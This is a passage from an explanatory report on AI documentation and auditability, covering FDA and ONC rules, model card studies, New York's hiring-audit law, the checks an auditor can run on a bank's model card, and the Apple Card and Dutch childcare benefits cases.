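ONC's argument that other rules already address the issue is only partly right. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use facts such as race, sex or age. The source attributes showed whether a tool used such facts, so removing these attributes makes it harder for hospitals to comply with the rule that ONC relies on. The FDA also does not review many of the tools in record systems.

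Nonalgorithmic also cites Medicare's trial of AI for deciding in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, bringing the total to 84%. The vendors' pay depended partly on savings from denials, which a label that covered funding might have revealed. But no label would have included the reversal rate, which came from government records of the outcomes that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The trial is therefore better evidence for keeping decision records than for keeping model cards.

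### What the FDA expects from device makers

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. In 2016, Congress decided that some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition for this exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify.

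Interpretability therefore has a legal effect here that it doesn't have under Article 13, because a developer who makes a tool readable may avoid FDA review altogether. This makes some sense, since a doctor can check a readable recommendation herself. But readable advice can still come from bad data, as it did when a rule list treated asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia. To notice such an error, the doctor would need to know something about the training data, and HTI-5 removes one place she could have looked for that information.

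For AI that counts as a device, the FDA published detailed draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its inputs, where the data came from, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how experts decided on the correct answers used in training and testing. It also covers performance in different groups of patients and monitoring after release, and it includes an example of a model card, which a manufacturer could use to tell doctors and patients about a device. Manufacturers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before relying on its details. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in another way.

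In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can submit a plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes, their risks and benefits, and the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Item 2(f) of the EU's technical file serves a similar purpose.

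Neither document requires a model to be interpretable to gain approval. A manufacturer can submit a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as the manufacturer documents the data and shows that the device works for the patients who will use it.

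## Does documentation make a system auditable?

Device makers' files, the EU's technical documentation and the loan bank's model card all rest on one assumption, that an outsider can check a system if its owner documents it well. The assumption combines five premises:

- The record exists.
- It is complete enough to answer the auditor's question.
- It is true of the version in use.
- Somebody able to judge it reads it.
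- What that person finds changes what happens next.

If each premise held for 80% of systems, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third. Researchers have mostly studied whether records exist and what they cover, because anyone can count published model cards. Checking whether a card is accurate requires access to the model, and it can take years to learn whether the card made any difference.

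### What published records leave out

In October 2022, Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, hosted 74,970 models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards' contents were a bigger problem. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

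Popular models now almost always have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models of one broad type in January 2026 and found cards for 498. Safety fields appeared in 376, but these often contained only a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested, which leaves a reader nothing to reproduce. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information the cards contained, so having more users doesn't seem to lead developers to write better cards.

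The cards are also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 20% mentioned interpretability, so a reader could not learn from the rest whether people can partly follow the model's decisions.

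Most of these cards are voluntary descriptions of free models, and a bank's internal files may be much better. Large AI companies can afford to document their models properly, but they don't do well either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 items of information, and the average was 41, down from 58 the year before. The 2025 index changed many of the items and added new companies, so part of the fall reflects those changes. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

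The developer xAI scored 14 in that index, the joint lowest, and about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, among the highest. Both scores could be fair, because the index covers training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, whereas the *Atlas* gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and severe risks, which xAI documents. Documentation can only be complete for a particular purpose, so an auditor needs to set criteria before reading it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets criteria for a New York law on hiring software, covering unequal outcomes, governance and risk assessment.

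Reporting gaps are common even in medical devices, which a regulator examines before they go on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of the devices it studied did not report the demographics of the patients used in testing, and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias. Reporting is somewhat better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the public summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth of the devices had complete figures for how often they detect a disease and how often they correctly rule it out.

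*Benefit-Risk Reporting* accepts that manufacturers send the FDA more than the public sees, although it expects the public summaries to include most data on safety and effectiveness. The additional material may help the FDA audit a device, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between two devices and can read only the summaries.

Some information is missing because nobody carried out the study that would provide it, and a more detailed form cannot fix that. For example, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of cleared devices whose title states its main result.

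### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of the link between documentation and auditing, because it requires both. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these records and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't show that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them need an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies to it. When the students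 found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignoring the law. The city could fix this by requiring employers that use such tools but consider themselves exempt to file their reasons.

City departments pose a similar problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But agencies could still have left tools out, and nobody can detect those omissions from a list the same agencies wrote.

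For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every hiring audit they could find, 116 in total. Most used data from real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real cases. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results would be about equal across groups whatever the hiring tool did.

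The audits had other gaps that made them hard to check. In 86% of them, the researchers couldn't find when the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they couldn't tell which jobs it was for. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a result had changed because the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

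Missing facts about applicants can also reverse a result. The audits compare groups by an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 90 of 200 women, or 45%. The ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the true selection rate for women could lie anywhere between

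90 / (200 + 50) = 36% and (90 + 50) / (200 + 50) = 56%

depending on how many of the 50 were women and how many of those the tool selected. Holding the men's rate at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.72 or as high as 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. It is unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, but even when the researchers divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% could.

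The law leaves many decisions about the audit to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gets access to the tool, or what evidence she should collect. They also set no limit on the impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply.

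Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller audited the city's work in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while state auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor. The difference suggests that the number of problems found depends heavily on who reads the records. The same article reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* suggests that the audit may have some effect, though the firm sells bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

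### How an auditor checks a record

Almost all studies of model cards score whether a statement is present, so a false card can score as well as a true one. To find out whether the loan bank's card is true, an auditor has to compare it with the system. Four checks cover most of the bank's claims.

| Check | Access the auditor needs | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests | The model, the test data and the test code | Misreported results, or results from another version |
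| Sample decision records | A full list of applications, the stored inputs and the old versions | Missing records, wrong inputs, decisions that nobody can reproduce |
| Compare version hashes | Files from the live system, and hashes that the bank couldn't have altered | A model that changed after the tests |
| Recalculate rule coverage | The decision tables and every applicant's inputs | A wrong coverage figure, or exceptions to a rule |

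The bank's card gives an error rate of 10.6% on 10,000 test loans. If the auditor reruns the same model on the same loans, she should get exactly 1,060 errors, and even 1,059 would mean that something is different. She can also test the model on 2,500 loans it has never seen. An error rate between about 9.3% and 11.9% on those loans could differ from the card's figure by chance alone. Neither test covers the kinds of people the bank used to refuse.

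To sample decision records, an auditor should draw names from the list of applications, not from the folder of records, or she will never notice a missing record. If she checks 300 decisions at random and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. But if a fault affects only a small group, such as 200 of 100,000 applicants, the sample has a better than even chance of missing all of them, so she needs a separate sample for each group she is worried about.

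A version hash is a checksum used to identify a file, like the one in the deferred applicant's decision record. If the hash of the live model matches the hash in the test report, the bank is using the file it tested. The auditor has to copy the file from the live system herself, since the bank could otherwise give her the tested file and run a different one. She also needs hashes for the decision tables, the pass mark and the program that prepares the inputs, because changing any of these could change a decision even if the model stays the same. The bank should deposit the hashes with an outside party on the day it releases each version, because a hash in its own database proves little if staff can rewrite it.

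None of this works for a model that the vendor runs and the bank reaches over the internet. The auditor can submit the same 500 applications every month and look for changes in the scores, but she can't tell what caused them. *Null Compliance* describes this problem in hiring, where employers usually lease their software and neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's data or how the tool works.

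A partially interpretable model lets an auditor recalculate coverage, the share of cases that its rules decide. The card lists coverage as 60% of applications. The auditor runs the decision tables on all of last year's 100,000 applicants and counts how many get an answer. She can do this without the black box or any repayment data. If she gets 52%, she runs the tables on the original test loans. If that gives 60%, the applicants have changed, but if it also gives 52%, the card was wrong from the start. The same run also reveals any applicant whom a rule declined but who got a loan without a recorded override.

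All four checks require access from inside the bank. A journalist or an applicant who has only the public model card can't carry out any of them, so publishing the card makes the system more transparent but barely more auditable.

### Records that software writes and checks

Software might fill in fields that people leave empty. Liang and colleagues found that in 542 of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, a model-building tool had added the text automatically. Few developers would have measured their emissions by hand.

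In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write whole model cards from the files and research papers of 48 models that already had good cards written by people. Of the generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had one faulty section. The main errors were guesses and claims that didn't match the cited source. The sections on caveats and recommendations, which call for judgement, resembled the human versions least.

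This is a good result for a first draft, and newer language models would probably do better. But the researchers chose their 48 models from the 1,000 most popular on Hugging Face and kept only those with long cards. The quality of the generated cards also depended heavily on having a research paper to draw on, and a bank's credit model rarely has one. A language model also can't report facts that are missing from the files, such as a branch manager's former practice of vouching for applicants in new jobs.

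Copying test results directly from the test is safer than typing them by hand. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, generate a card this way for a model that estimates the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. The software runs the tests, and the protocol calls for storing the version numbers of the code and data beside each result, so that an auditor can trace a figure to the run that produced it. Most of the work went into organising the data and choosing test scenarios, and producing the card was then fairly easy. This method prevents typing errors in the results, but the card can still report the wrong test.

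Machine-readable formats don't solve missing information. An AI bill of materials, for example, is a machine-readable file that lists a model's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 of these files, generated from Hugging Face. Basic identifying fields were well covered, but the fields that should come from the model card were on average only 19.5% complete. According to research cited in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), such files are hard to produce or audit because developers never recorded the data.

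*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that compares a developer's model card with five laws and proposals, including the EU's AI Act and the GDPR. A language model scores how relevant each provision is and how likely the developer's system is to violate it. The check takes under two minutes and costs about $3, while some commercial compliance software costs more than $100,000 a year.

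The researchers compared the tool's scores with those of human experts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for violations. Between 87% and 94% of the scores were within one point of the experts' labels. That is accurate enough for a small lender to see which provisions to worry about, but not to certify anything, since one point could be the difference between a minor concern and a breach.

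*PASTA* also relies on the card's description of the system without checking that it is true. If the loan bank writes that staff review refusals on request, the tool will count this in the bank's favour even if nobody answers the requests. If one language model writes the card and another approves it, the bank could have a complete file and a good score without anyone there having thought about the model. Automated checks are most useful for finding empty fields and contradictions, such as a card and a decision table that give different pass marks. A person with access to the system still has to find out which one is right.

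### Do people use the records?

The best experiment on datasheets involved only 23 engineers. For *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave them a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. However, the participants knew they were being watched, and noticing a problem is easier than delaying a product to fix it.

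Writing a record may help as much as reading one. Bhat and colleagues, in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), built a tool that reminds data scientists about missing sections of the model card, especially those on ethics, while they write code. They report that it improved the documentation in a lab study. In the newer study of *PASTA*, 12 practitioners took 28 minutes on average to complete its model card. They found it hard work but said it made them think about how they had designed the system. These were short sessions with volunteers, so they don't show that people would keep up the documentation for years in a busy office.

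Auditors need documentation that outsiders can understand, and interviews suggest that practitioners often struggle to write it. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet. The participants had trouble imagining what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and didn't see how the questions related to responsible AI. They wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used. Mamirov and colleagues also blame incentives, since documentation takes staff away from the product and may help competitors. They add that the facts are spread across teams that rarely talk to each other.

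Writing time alone doesn't explain why documentation is neglected. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Over the next three weeks, downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. People evidently notice a card when they choose a model, but the experiment didn't measure whether they read the limitations or used the model more carefully.

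Organisations that buy models don't always check them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a survey in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy and 56.9% assessed it for bias. That is more checking than one might expect given how poor public documentation is, but many hospitals still rely on the vendor's documentation.

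### The Apple Card and the Dutch childcare benefits

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits.

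The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. For each customer who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit scores, debts and income. The department explained that spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for instance if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

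The department resolved this case using records of individual decisions. A model card could have stated that the model didn't use sex, but the department needed applicants' data to test whether women got worse results than men with similar finances. It also had staff who could analyse those data and the legal power to demand them. The customers had neither, and they waited 16 months for an answer that the bank could have given them from its own files. The report criticised the bank for its poor customer service and lack of transparency. The records can't show whether it is fair to judge spouses who share everything by their separate credit histories.

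Records helped much less in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received, often because of small paperwork mistakes. From 2013, a self-learning model helped select applications for checks by giving each one a risk score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked high-scoring applications weren't told why the scores were high. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as a risk indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

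An honest model card would have listed nationality among the inputs. The people who ran the model could already have known this, so the card would have helped only if someone else had read it, but an outsider might then have objected years earlier. The card would not have prevented most of the harm, because the model influenced whom officials investigated, while the demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law. When parents asked for their files to defend themselves, some received pages that the authority had almost entirely blacked out.

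At least one accurate record reached people who could have acted on it. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about a group of parents who had lost their benefits in a fraud investigation. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, a few months before the government resigned over the scandal.
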